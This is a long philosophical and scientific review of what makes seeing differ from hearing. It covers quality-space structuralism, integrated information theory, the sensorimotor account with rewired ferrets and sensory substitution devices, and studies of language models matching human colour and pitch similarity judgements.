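Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, describe a finding about V1 and V4, two areas of the visual cortex. Researchers can tell which colour a person is looking at from the activity in either area, but only V4 has distances between activity patterns that match the similarities people experience between colours. This suggests that V4 is part of the basis of colour experience and V1 is not, and that the arrangement of information matters, not just its presence. For neural networks, that would make RSA more relevant than a linear map.

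Fleming and Shea add that this method does not depend on structuralism. A researcher can use the similarities between colours to locate the neural basis of colour experience even if those similarities are not what makes red look red.

*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (Smith, 2026) reviews similar evidence for three senses. Neural responses to colour vary along red–green and blue–yellow axes, and responses to pitch form continuous paths on which octaves recur. For touch, the hands and face take up far more of the cortex than their size would suggest, which matches their greater sensitivity. This evidence is less direct, because the amount of cortex devoted to a body part does not measure the distance between patterns of activity.

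Smith does not propose a theory of consciousness and notes that similar representational structure can occur with or without conscious experience. Smith also excludes speculation about consciousness in artificial systems, so the review offers no support for extending the argument to networks.

### Where the quality space might be

Fleming and Shea distinguish two ways in which a quality space could affect experience. On the more modest view, people experience only the relations between qualities that are present, such as the contrast between a red apple and a green leaf. On the whole-structure view, a single patch of red gets its character from the entire space, including colours not in view. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to every other place on the map. A creature that could experience only one kind of flash would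 not experience it as having any particular colour.

Some theories of consciousness are easier to reconcile with the whole-structure view than others. Localist theories attribute experience to activity in the brain's sensory areas. In global workspace theories, content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to other processes. In higher-order theories, it becomes conscious when the brain represents or monitors its own sensory states. Global workspace and higher-order theories both have full-content versions, in which a further brain state has to represent the sensory content again, and lean versions, in which it does not have to.

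| Theory | Where the quality space lies | Can colours that are not present affect an experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | Sensory areas | Yes |
| Full-content workspace or higher-order | A further representation of the sensory content, often in the prefrontal cortex | Only if that representation reproduces the whole space |
| Lean workspace or higher-order | Sensory areas, with a separate process that makes the content conscious | Yes |

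A direct test of the whole-structure view would change the space while keeping the current activity the same. Researchers could disable neurons that encode colours far from red, then use light-controlled stimulation to recreate the exact activity pattern that red produced before. If the experience changed, the rest of the space must have contributed to it, and if not, only the relations actually present would matter.

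Existing evidence does not separate the effect of connections from the effect of activity. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, training meant to strengthen connections between two points in the visual field also changed the distance people perceived between other, untrained points. But the training may have changed the activity those points produce, and that alone could have changed the experience.

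Another test could separate full-content theories from the rest. These theories predict that any structure present in sensory areas but missing from the further representation will not affect experience, though it may still affect behaviour. Researchers would need to alter the sensory activity and the further representation at once, which is difficult. As a first step, Fleming and Shea suggest checking whether damage to the prefrontal cortex, or magnetic stimulation of it, changes people's similarity judgements.

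So far, the recordings somewhat favour sensory areas. When people look at an image for a long time, overall activity in visual areas falls, but the distances between patterns stay the same. Prefrontal patterns don't last as long, and their geometry stretches or shrinks depending on which features matter for the task. However, similarity judgements also vary with attention and task, so the changes in prefrontal geometry could still match changes in experience.

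### From colours to whole senses

Fleming and Shea find good evidence for quality spaces within senses, but comparisons between senses still need testing. People can easily say whether orange is more like red or green, but they have no obvious way to say whether one object's colour is more like another object's size or its smell. Fleming and Shea call for experiments to measure how consistently people answer such questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the qualities probably have no common space.

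Rosenthal's method implies that the senses do not share a common space. Two stimuli are just noticeably different only if a person could not tell them apart if they were physically any closer. No adjustment to a light will make it indistinguishable from a sound, so no chain of just noticeable differences leads from red to middle C. Rosenthal uses this to distinguish the senses without appealing to what they are like. By the same reasoning, sight and touch have separate spaces even for shape, and infants have to learn how the two correspond.

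This is a clear way to count senses, but it does not explain how they differ in character. Two spaces with the same shape would count as two senses if no chain of steps joined them. A structuralist therefore has to explain the difference by either the shape of each sense's space or a larger structure that contains both spaces.

People do compare some experiences across senses, such as when they match certain sounds to certain shapes. According to *On sensory similarities* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2026), such similarities can come from shared experienced qualities, similar organisation, or shared emotional or other meaning. Someone who says that scarlet is like the sound of a trumpet may do so because both seem bold, which would reveal little about the structure of colour or sound.

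Macpherson argues that researchers can define a non-arbitrary space in which each sense has a position. They could use this space to compare whole senses. But it could explain what each sense's experiences are like only if its dimensions did not already describe this.

### Symmetry groups

In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026) propose a way to compare the shapes of two senses without putting red and middle C in the same space. They start with changes to one quality of an experience that leave others the same. A note can rise in pitch and still sound like a piano, and a patch of color can change hue but keep its saturation and lightness. A set of such changes forms a mathematical group if making any two in succession has the same effect as another change in the set, the set includes a reverse for every change, and one of the changes leaves everything as it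 was.

The framework applies to encoders that follow these changes in an orderly way, a property called equivariance:

*f*(*g* · *x*) = ρ(*g*) · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input, *g* is the change, *f* is the encoder and ρ(*g*) is the matching change in the representation. For example, moving a picture of a cat to the right and then detecting its edges gives the same result as detecting the edges and then moving them. Applying every change in the group to one representation traces out a path or surface called an orbit. If different changes lead to different representations, the orbit has the same overall form as the group.

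Rotations of the hue circle form the group SO(2), in which two half-turns bring every hue back to where it started. Pitch shifts form the group ℝ, the real numbers under addition, in which repeating a nonzero shift never leads back to the start. No relabelling can turn one group into the other, so hue forms a closed loop and pitch an open line. Coiling that line into a helix can bring notes an octave apart closer together, but it is still an open line. The group alone therefore does not determine the distances that represent the similarity of octaves.

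Oizumi and colleagues propose that differences of this kind distinguish the senses. They assign what stays the same under every change, such as whether an object is a cat or a dog, to a separate part of the geometry that depends on learning and can vary from person to person. If they are right, studies that compare how image and language models arrange categories mostly measure the learned part, rather than the part that distinguishes one sense from another.

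The paper acknowledges that nobody has rigorously established these symmetries or definitively identified the neural activity behind the experiences. Exact equivariance is also an idealisation, since a pitch can only be shifted so far before the sound becomes inaudible. The paper does not offer symmetry as a test for consciousness and takes no position on whether the character of an experience is relational. Its framework gives structuralists a possible structural difference between the senses, but no new reason to believe structuralism.

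One circle and one line are also not enough to tell two senses apart. Shifts in visual position form the group ℝ², and shifts in the position of a touch on a surface may form much the same group. If octaves count as equivalent, pitch forms a circle, as hue does. Oizumi and colleagues let each sense have a combination of groups and assume that the combinations differ, but they do not work out the full combination for any sense.

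Researchers could look for these orbits in artificial networks, but finding a closed loop for hue would show little. Rotating a photograph's hues through a full circle restores the original photograph, so the path through an image network must close even if the network's weights are random. It would be more informative to measure whether the path keeps different hues apart, and whether the same hue rotation has a similar effect on photographs of different objects.

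### One causal structure for all the senses

Integrated information theory (IIT) places all of a person's experiences in one structure, made of causes and effects rather than similarity judgements. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Qualia*, begin with what a system's present state reveals about its previous one. Their simplest example is a light detector consisting of a sensor and a second part that copies it. Each part can be on or off, so there are four possible states, each with a prior probability *q* of 1/4. If the second part is now on, the sensor must have been on a moment ago, which leaves two states with a probability *p* of 1/2 each. The system has generated

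Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) = 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit

A camera chip with a million such detectors generates a million bits, but it would generate just as many if someone cut it into separate detectors. The chip therefore has no integrated information, which is the information a whole generates beyond what its parts generate separately. In IIT, the amount of integrated information, written Φ, is the amount of consciousness.

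The character of the experience depends on how the connections generate this information. Balduzzi and Tononi define a space with one axis for each possible state of the system, so a system of four on-off elements needs 16 axes. Each point in this space gives the probability of every previous state. If no connections are taken into account, all previous states are equally likely. Including a connection changes the probabilities, which moves the point, and an arrow represents this move. The arrows for all combinations of connections form a shape, and according to IIT this shape completely specifies what the experience is like.

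Arrows are tangled when their connections generate more information together than separately. Sight and hearing are densely tangled parts of the shape, and colour is a smaller part within sight. Seeing light differs from hearing a note because the brain's connections distinguish light from darkness, from each colour and from every sound. The simple detector has no such connections. Its minimal experience would stay the same if a heat sensor replaced its light sensor, so the source of a signal does not by itself make an experience visual.

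IIT also implies that inactive parts of a system affect experience. A silent neuron contributes because its silence rules out earlier states that would have made it fire. Disabling neurons that were already silent should therefore change the experience, even though the firing pattern stays the same. The proposed test of the whole-structure view would also check this prediction.

Later work on IIT attributes the feeling that space is extended to grids of connections in the brain, and the feeling that time flows to grids whose connections run in one direction. Oizumi and colleagues instead attribute spatial experience to shifts in the input that the brain has learned to follow. Studying a brain area that has a grid of connections but no orderly response to such shifts could help decide between the two accounts.

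The main difficulty is calculating the shape. Each additional element doubles the number of axes, so a system of only 100 elements needs about 10³⁰ axes. Nobody can therefore directly check whether sight and hearing are densely tangled parts of the shape for a human brain.

### Why activations on a computer are not enough

According to IIT, a pattern of activity cannot by itself determine an experience. Balduzzi and Tononi describe two systems of three elements that are in the same state and have the same Φ of 3 bits, but have different connections and so different shapes. In their most extreme example, a device copies the state of every neuron in a human brain, but its parts do not affect one another, so it would have no experience. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap would all score the device as a perfect match for the brain.

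Connections may therefore seem better to study than activations. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, tested whether one can tell from a network's weights which sense it was trained on. They trained small encoders, each with 256 inputs and 16 outputs, on patches of greyscale photographs or spectrograms. Each encoder's patches came from one of 41 classes, such as aeroplanes or the sound of air conditioners. Another network then learned to compress the encoders' weights into short vectors, without access to their activations.

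A simple classifier used these vectors to identify the sense correctly for all 4,100 test encoders, including those trained on classes new to the compressing network. A classifier given the raw weights labelled every encoder as visual. For 20 of the classes, ten from each sense, the exact class could also be identified from the vectors 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when guessing from the sense alone.

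The result confirms that training on photographs and training on spectrograms produce different weights, as the work on efficient coding would suggest. But the weights also differed somewhat between classes within a sense, so a detectable difference in weights is not enough to make two networks differ in the way seeing differs from hearing. Kanai and colleagues present the link to experience as speculation, and relate it to both IIT and the sensorimotor view, which holds that what an experience is like depends on how input changes as the perceiver acts.

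IIT concerns physical parts that affect one another, so the weights of a network running on an ordinary computer are not the relevant connections either. On a digital chip, the network's units are numbers in memory with no wires joining them, and the same arithmetic circuits calculate one layer after another. An image network and a sound network can run on the same chip, whose wiring resembles neither network's diagram.

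Under IIT, the shape depends on how the chip's transistors affect one another, and it can change with the chip's physical state, which differs between the two programs. The distances between activations describe only the calculation the chip carries out. If IIT is correct, those distances are not evidence of what an experience is like or whether there is one.

A chip with a physical part for every unit and a physical link for every weight would be a different case, because its wiring would match the network's diagram. Even that might not be enough, because in later versions of IIT a system has no integrated information if signals pass through it in only one direction, as they do in many image and sound encoders.

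## The case that use and action fix what an experience is like

Structuralism and integrated information theory both explain what an experience is like in terms of relations within the perceiver. The sensorimotor view also includes the perceiver's movements in its explanation. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argue that seeing differs from hearing because movements of the eyes, head and body affect visual and auditory input differently.

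### How input changes with movement

O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel whose control cables have been mixed up. The lights on the panel no longer mean what they did, but the engineers can work out which belong to the cameras and which to the robot arms by pressing buttons and watching which lights change. The brain is in a similar position, because nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye rather than the ear. But signals from the eye and the ear change in different ways when the perceiver moves, and O'Regan and Noë call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies.

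| Movement | Effect on visual input | Effect on auditory input |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the eyes | The image shifts and distorts | None |
| Blinking | The image goes blank | None |
| Turning the head | The image shifts | The delay between the two ears changes |
| Stepping towards an object | The image expands | The sound gets louder at almost the same pitch |

The effect of a head turn on hearing is easy to estimate. A distant sound from an angle θ to one side reaches the nearer ear first, by roughly

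Δ*t* = (*d*/*c*) sin θ

where *d* is the distance between the ears and *c* is the speed of sound. If the ears are 20 centimetres apart, turning the head 30 degrees away from a barking dog changes the delay from zero to about 0.3 milliseconds. Moving only the eyes leaves it at zero.

These rules come from the sense organ, while others come from how objects appear to a sense. For example, a person sees only the front of a bottle, from some distance, and its colour changes with the lighting, but a hand can wrap around most of the bottle, which feels the same in any light. O'Regan and Noë think the rules that come from the organ account for most of the felt difference between the senses.

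The rules do not depend on the brain's code. When the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, so the brain's response stays the same. This would hold even if the eye's optics badly distorted the line, although the distortion could change the distances that RSA compares between the brain's responses to different shapes.

A perceiver also has to know the rules in the practical way that a driver knows how a car handles. O'Regan and Noë give the example of a missile that follows an aeroplane by camera. When the missile turns left, the image of the aeroplane moves right, and a working guidance system allows for this. A broken one still receives the image but cannot use it. O'Regan and Noë hold that awareness, in machines as well as animals, also requires using this skill in thought and planning. A driver absorbed in conversation, for example, can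 follow the car ahead without noticing that it is red.

On this view, an experience is something a perceiver does. The feel of driving a Porsche consists in how the car responds to the pedal and takes corners, and there is no further sensation of Porsche-driving. O’Regan and Noë say the same of seeing red, and conclude that there is no gap between brain activity and experience left to explain. Few people who think there is a gap will accept this, because they can grant that a perceiver has all the relevant skills and still ask why using them feels like anything. Hurley and Noë defend a more modest version, which leaves that question open and explains only why an experience is of one kind rather than another.

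### Dominance and deference

If the kind of experience depended only on where in the brain activity occurs, activity in an area would produce its usual kind of experience whatever signals reached it. Hurley and Noë call this dominance. In the opposite case, which they call deference, the kind of experience changes to match the area's new input.

Dominance and deference both seem to happen. After some people lose an arm, a touch on the face activates the area that used to respond to the arm, and they feel the touch on the missing arm as well as on the face, which is an example of dominance. The clearest human case of deference is Braille reading in people blind from an early age, which activates the visual cortex. When researchers disturbed that area with magnetic pulses, these readers made mistakes and reported missing dots, extra dots or dots that made no sense. In sighted people, pulses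 to the same area disturb sight but not touch.

Hurley and Noë expect deference when the rerouting brings the area into a new pattern of sensorimotor contingencies and the person can explore that pattern. Otherwise the new input "dangles", cut off from the person's own movements. When an experimenter strokes an amputee's face, for example, the touch does not result from anything the amputee does. Hurley and Noë predict that the feeling in the missing arm would give way if amputees stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror.

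Synaesthesia is harder for Hurley and Noë to explain. Some people see colours when they hear words, and brain scans show activity in an area involved in colour vision. These people have seen the colours for as long as they can remember and have had years to explore them, yet the area keeps its visual character. Hurley and Noë admit that they have no worked-out account, but suggest that the colours may dangle too. Unless researchers can measure dangling independently, that explanation could fit any case of dominance.

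Makin and Krakauer (2023) also dispute some of the evidence. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, they revisit many of the classic studies of animals and patients and doubt that intact brain tissue takes on new functions after injury or sensory loss. If they are right, the amputees' brains may have changed much less than this account assumes, and the visual cortex of blind readers may have had connections for touch all along, which loss of sight merely unmasked. But the magnetic pulses would still have caused errors of touch, so activity in visual cortex would not always be visual.

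### The rewired ferrets

Ferrets provide a more drastic test, because surgeons can reroute their nerves at birth. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how surgeons damage a midbrain area that normally receives signals from the eyes and cut the pathway that carries sound towards the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex.

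The auditory cortex of these animals develops a map of the visual field. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports that its responses resemble those of the primary visual cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes groups of neurons that respond most to lines at the same angle, a hallmark of the visual cortex. The rewired area kept its links with other auditory areas and grew none to the visual cortex, so its visual responses did not come from joining the visual system.

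To find out how the animals perceive light through this route, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), a blog post, explains the design:

1. The ferret learns to go left when a light reaches the normal side of its brain, and right when it hears a sound.
2. The experimenters then show a light where only the rewired side can detect it.
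3. If activity in auditory cortex still seems like sound to the ferret, it should go right. If it seems like light, it should go left.

The ferrets went left. They had learned the rule with the other side of the brain, so they must have treated the new signal as more like a light than a sound.

Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual, but their choice between left and right is not enough to show this. A ferret cannot answer "neither", and might have gone left because of an experience unlike either sight or hearing but slightly closer to sight. Hurley and Noë report a related doubt from Ned Block, that rewiring might change what a brain area represents and does without changing what its activity is like. They therefore rely more on the Braille readers, who can describe what they feel.

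*Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts the further objection that the ferrets discriminated less finely through the rewired route and so did not have the same kind of vision as normal animals. This difference matters for the question the objection addressed, whether different brain structures can produce exactly the same mental state. It matters less here, because less detailed vision is still vision, as it is for a short-sighted person.

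The ferret results are evidence against the idea that location alone fixes the kind of experience, but they do not favour action over structure. Rewiring gave the auditory cortex both input that changed with the animal's eye movements and a map and tuning like those of the visual cortex. A structuralist would therefore predict the same choice as Hurley and Noë.

### Seeing by touch and by sound

Sensory substitution devices separate the two factors better because they leave the nerves unchanged. In Paul Bach-y-Rita's system, a video camera controls an array of up to 20 by 20 vibrators on a blind person's back. In the earliest trials the camera stood still, and people mostly failed to identify the objects in front of it. They succeeded once they could move the camera themselves, and then perceived the objects as out in space. O'Regan and Noë take this as direct support for their theory.

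Practice changed more than users' accuracy. Practised users could switch the array from the back to the forehead without difficulty. The vibrators were in two blocks, one on each side of the spine, but users perceived no gap in the scene. When someone zoomed in one user's camera, suddenly enlarging the image, the user raised his arms in front of him and threw his head back, although the vibrations were on his back.

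A moving camera also provides more information than a still one, which could explain why people recognised more. Hurley and Noë add that users still felt only touch when someone else moved the camera. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of controlling the camera, but passive users also do not know where the camera is pointing, so they cannot tell where an object is. The result shows that people need to know about their own movements to perceive objects at a distance this way. It does not settle whether the experience is visual, because people also hear things at a distance.

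A much simpler device shows how such knowledge works. In experiments by Charles Lenay, blind or blindfolded people wore a single light sensor on one finger and received a beep or a vibration whenever it pointed at a lamp. If the hand moves sideways by *d* from a position straight in front of a lamp at distance *L*, the finger has to turn by

θ = arctan(*d*/*L*)

to stay on target. After a movement of 10 centimetres, this is about 11 degrees for a lamp half a metre away and 3 degrees for one two metres away. The user can therefore feel the distance in how far the finger has to turn. O’Regan and Noë report that users soon stopped noticing the signals and sensed objects in front of them, even at moments when the device was silent.

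Beeps and vibrations worked equally well, which O'Regan and Noë take as support for their view, since only the rules of movement mattered. But this also limits what the device can show about how the senses differ. It gave people a sense of where things are, which sight, hearing and touch can all provide, but nothing that only sight provides, such as colour.

Other devices turn pictures into sound. *Autoencoding sensory substitution* (Tóth, 2019) describes The vOICe, a 1992 system on which most later ones build. It translates camera images one at a time, and each pixel's position and shade determine what it adds to the sound. Longer sounds carry more detail but lag further behind the scene, which makes them harder to connect with what the hands feel. Practical use takes months of training, and people who lost their sight late may need five years before a sound automatically brings a visual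 experience.

To shorten the sounds, Tóth trained a neural network that converts an image into sound, passes the sound through a model of human hearing, and reconstructs the image from the result. Tóth then spent five days blindfolded, learning to tell hand postures apart by ear. A second experiment tested reaching for objects on a table. In both, accuracy rose above chance within a few hours. This shows that the sounds carried information about shape and position that someone could learn to use without any visual experience.

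### What users report

Users' reports are too mixed to settle whether they see. Those who locate objects in space through the device's vibrations can still feel the vibrations on their skin, for instance when one hurts. Bach-y-Rita put "see" in quotation marks, partly because users were disappointed to feel no emotion when the device showed them pictures of people they loved. O'Regan and Noë reply that such emotions may be tied to the senses through which a person first came to love someone. In their view, the device gives limited sight, without colour or binocular depth, much like that of a colour-blind person with one eye.

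The reply is reasonable, but the reports can still be read either way. People blind from birth have no earlier sight to compare with the new experience, while those who lost their sight later can make that comparison but may be recalling visual images they have learned to associate with the signals.

A similar dispute arose over people with normal sight who wore goggles that swap left and right. James Taylor reported that, after long practice, things came to look as if they were on their true side. One wearer who had practised cycling saw buildings correctly while the writing on their signs still looked reversed. Charles Harris argued that vision stays reversed, but the felt position of the limbs shifts to match it, and the reversed scene comes to seem normal. Hurley and Noë answer that if the two accounts imply exactly the same practical skills, they also imply the same experience. That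 answer follows from the sensorimotor view, so it is not evidence for that view.

### Words on the skin

In *Metamodal Coupling of Vibrotactile and Auditory Speech Processing Systems*, Damera, Malone and colleagues (2023) varied the code instead of the opportunity to act. They trained 20 sighted and hearing adults to recognise spoken words that a device had turned into vibrations. One group learned a "vocoded" code that closely followed the timing of speech, and the other learned a "token-based" code that did not. Both codes preserved the similarities between words, and both groups learned the words equally well.

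The groups performed similarly, but brain scans after training showed that only the group with the vocoded pattern responded to the vibrations in areas of the superior temporal gyrus that respond to heard speech. Activity in auditory and touch areas also became more closely linked in that group alone. Damera and colleagues conclude that a new sense can recruit an area only if its signals match the way the area already represents its usual input, and that sharing a task is not enough.

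The result is hard to explain if all such recruitment depends on action. The codes differed in how they represented speech, but neither gave people a new way to explore it by moving. The result also limits what we can conclude from similarity scores, because both codes preserved the similarities among the words but only one engaged the speech areas.

None of this establishes that the vibrations sounded like speech. People can recognise words by touch while feeling only touch, and a brain area can respond to a signal without producing the kind of experience it usually produces. Studies in which people feel and hear speech together show that touch can help hearing, but not that the vibrations themselves are heard. *Can you feel what I am saying?* found that vibrations in time with a speaker's voice improved comprehension among competing talkers and helped the right auditory cortex follow the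 syllables. Schulte, Marozeau and colleagues (2025), in *Vibrotactile speech cues are associated with enhanced auditory processing*, link such vibrations to stronger processing in the temporal lobe.

### Dreams, imagery and paralysis

O'Regan and Noë hold that a perceiver needs to know how movement would affect the input. They do not claim that every experience requires movement, which would be refuted by dreams, by people picturing a face with their eyes closed, and by the fact that paralysed people do not go blind. A paralysed person can have learned how movement affects the input when they could still control what they saw. Similarly, on this view, a motionless listener hears a sound as a sound because signals from the auditory nerve have always changed in the ways typical of hearing.

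O'Regan and Noë also predict that dreams should differ from waking sight, because a dreamer has no world to look at again. They cite the dream researcher Stephen LaBerge, who told them that writing on a sign in a dream changes each time the dreamer looks at it. This fits the rival view just as well as theirs, because a brain that builds its own pictures might also fail to keep small details constant.

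The reply leaves O'Regan and Noë open to an objection. They accept that brain activity is enough to produce a dream, but they also argue that a brain state cannot determine what a waking person sees, just as one dancer's posture does not determine a dance for two. A critic can ask why stored knowledge, if it is enough in sleep, should not also be enough in waking life, with the world merely supplying the input. O'Regan and Noë grant that the brain represents the rules of movement, so the disagreement is partly about whether the brain has to represent a scene or the effects of moving through it.

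### Does the sense itself add anything?

Representationalists hold that what an experience is like depends on its content, which is what it represents, but they disagree about whether content alone settles what the experience is like. According to intermodal representationalism, two experiences with the same content must feel the same, even if they belong to different senses. Intramodal representationalism limits this claim to experiences within one sense, because each sense also affects what an experience is like. Block's example of seeing and hearing the same fall supports the intramodal view if the two experiences can have exactly the same content.

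Bourget argues for the intermodal view from experiences that combine senses. When a dog barks at someone, that person sees the dog, hears the noise and perceives the dog as making it. Listing a dog, a noise and a causal relation does not capture this, because the same list would fit a noise that somehow produced a dog. The experience must therefore represent a single connected content:

∃*x* ∃*y* (Dog(*x*) ∧ Bark(*y*) ∧ Causes(*x*, *y*))

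In words, there is a dog and a barking noise, and the first causes the second.

On the intermodal view, anyone who experiences this whole also experiences its parts. The part about the dog's look is visual, and the part about the noise is auditory, solely because of what each represents.

The intramodal view needs something more, because it allows the same content to occur in different senses. A dog's shape, for example, might be available to sight and also to hearing by echo. Bourget considers the ways in which the experience of the barking dog could then have its character:

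- The whole might be visual or auditory. But the person does not see the noise, and does not hear the dog's shape.
- The whole might have a neutral character that belongs to no sense. But then nothing ensures that the person sees the dog's shape instead of hearing it.
- Each part might have its own sense, with the dog seen and the noise heard. But this leaves out the fact that the dog makes the noise.
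- The person might represent the whole in a neutral way while also seeing the dog and hearing the noise. This covers everything, but the description of the senses now repeats much of the content.

The repetition gets worse as the scene grows. If the person also smells a second dog, the description has to specify that one dog barks and is seen while the other is only smelled. The description then contains the whole content, and Bourget finds it implausible that so much of an experience consists of features that represent nothing. Representing the whole neutrally also seems to require representing each part neutrally, so the person would experience the dog once by sight and once neutrally.

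The argument is directed at representationalists who think that an experience of a barking dog contains a visual and an auditory part. Michael Tye, who also defends the intermodal view, holds that there is only one experience, with no separate parts for each sense. An intramodal representationalist could also accept the complicated account needed to explain Block's example. Bourget shows that needing this account is a serious drawback of the view, but he doesn't show that the view is false.

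If the intermodal view is right, comparing what image and sound networks represent is relevant to how seeing and hearing differ. But the telltale-pixel experiments of Dujmović and colleagues showed that distances between representations are an uncertain guide to what those representations are about.

### Encoders that never move

On the sensorimotor view, the comparison leaves out the difference that matters most. The rules of a sense relate three things, which one can write as

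*x*′ = *F*(*x*, *a*)

where *x* is the present input, *a* is a movement and *x*′ is the input that follows. Seeing and hearing differ in *F*. A collection of photographs or recordings contains many examples of *x* but no *a*, and an encoder trained on it never does anything that affects what it receives next. Similarity scores such as RSA would therefore be the same whether the camera that took the photographs could turn or not.

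Video also supplies *x*′, but usually not the movement. An expanding image of a dog may mean that the dog is approaching or that the camera is, and without data on the camera's movement, a network has to infer which from the images alone. Cropping a photograph is a little like shifting one's gaze, but training on altered copies of a picture teaches the network to disregard such changes, whereas a perceiver in O'Regan and Noë's sense has to expect them.

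The symmetry groups of Oizumi and colleagues come closer, because they describe how a representation changes when the input changes. But they do not distinguish an object moving left from a head turning right, and O'Regan and Noë hold that knowing this difference is part of seeing.

A robot could send commands to its cameras and microphones and learn to predict how each command changes the image and the sound. Researchers could then compare the learned rules instead of the responses to stored files. For example, they could check whether the network predicts that closing the camera's shutter will change the image but not the sound. O'Regan and Noë think that having exactly the same knowledge requires a body that is alike in all relevant details, so on their view even a robot that had mastered both sets of rules would not see or hear as people do. They would call it aware only if it also used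 this knowledge in thought and planning.

Their answer about paralysis complicates the case of the stored photographs. If a person who can no longer move still sees, the robot's network might also keep its knowledge after engineers disconnected it from the motors and gave it only photographs. Its responses to them could have exactly the same geometry as those of an encoder that had never controlled a camera. On the sensorimotor view, the two networks would still differ, because only one had learned what its own movements do.

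## Objections to inferring experience from network representations

On the sensorimotor view, we cannot infer experience from a passive encoder's geometry, because the encoder has never acted. A structuralist can reject that view, but still has to explain how language models, which have no senses, reproduce much of the structure of human colour, pitch and taste perception.

### Colour and pitch from text

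*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this structure written language contains. The team asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli. Each prompt had a sentence about the task, a rating scale, three example pairs with human ratings, and the new pair. Colours appeared only as codes, such as #FF0000 for red, and notes only as frequencies. The team averaged ten model ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with people's ratings.

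| Domain | Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 notes over two octaves | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human participants agreed with each other at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, and a map of the ratings from GPT-3, which trained only on text, formed a helix.

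The models could not have memorised the pitch and consonant ratings, which were new. They might have relied on tables of musical notes for the frequencies. To test this, Marjieh and colleagues shifted each frequency by a tenth of a semitone. GPT-4's correlation stayed high, at 0.95.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but this probably explains little of its success. Its advantage over the other models was about as large for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15). It did no better with images of the colours (0.77) than with their names (0.79) or codes (0.84), although the test with images used no example ratings. Given only the words that people associate with each colour, it still reached 0.53.

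A high correlation can hide disagreement about individual colours. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* therefore uses a harder test, with 93 colours and ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision. The alignment method had to match the colours using only the ratings, and random matching would get about 1 per cent right.

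| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| Distances in CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distances between screen values (red, green, blue) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| 257 people with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The two colour formulas failed almost completely, so GPT-4 did not simply calculate distances from the codes. But images may have contributed to its score of 91.4 per cent. GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, usually paired a colour with a similar one instead of the right one. Text alone evidently gives a model the broad arrangement of colours, but it is unclear whether it can also give the details.

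By both measures, GPT-4 matches people with typical colour vision more closely than colour-blind people do. Yet colour-blind people certainly have visual experiences, and most see some colours. If a structural match were evidence of colour experience, there would be stronger evidence of typical colour experience in GPT-4 than in colour-blind people.

### Structure inside the models

These tests compare models' answers, whereas *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) examines the representations inside several open models. Singh and Chopra gave each model short prompts naming a colour code, a frequency or a taste. They recorded the activations for the last token of each prompt and compared the distances between them with human similarity data at every layer. In the middle layers, colours formed a circle and frequencies a smooth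 arc. The maps were two-dimensional, so they could not have shown a helix. Tastes fell into roughly the human arrangement, but the distances between individual tastes matched less well. In all three domains, the structure weakened in later layers. Singh and Chopra warn that this structure is not evidence of human-like perception.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found much weaker agreement with CIELAB when they used people's descriptions of colours instead of colour codes. Similarity scores ranged from 0 to 0.2, again peaking before the final layers. Scores between languages were higher, from 0.15 to 0.7. The models therefore organise colour words somewhat similarly across languages, but this organisation only loosely matches how colours look.

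Part of this gap comes from the descriptions, which include "garden's darkest night" as well as "dark green". CIELAB is also an imperfect standard, since the alignment method could hardly match it to people's own ratings. Even so, a simple classifier identified colour categories from the models' representations with 96.7 per cent accuracy at the layers where agreement with CIELAB was highest, so a model can evidently have information about colours without arranging them as people see them.

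Language also covers some kinds of experience better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts. According to a summary by the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2025), agreement was highest for concepts unrelated to the senses or movement, lower for sensory concepts and lowest for concepts of movement. One suggested reason is that people write less about how movements feel. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* replies that weak sensory representations in current models do not rule out better ones.

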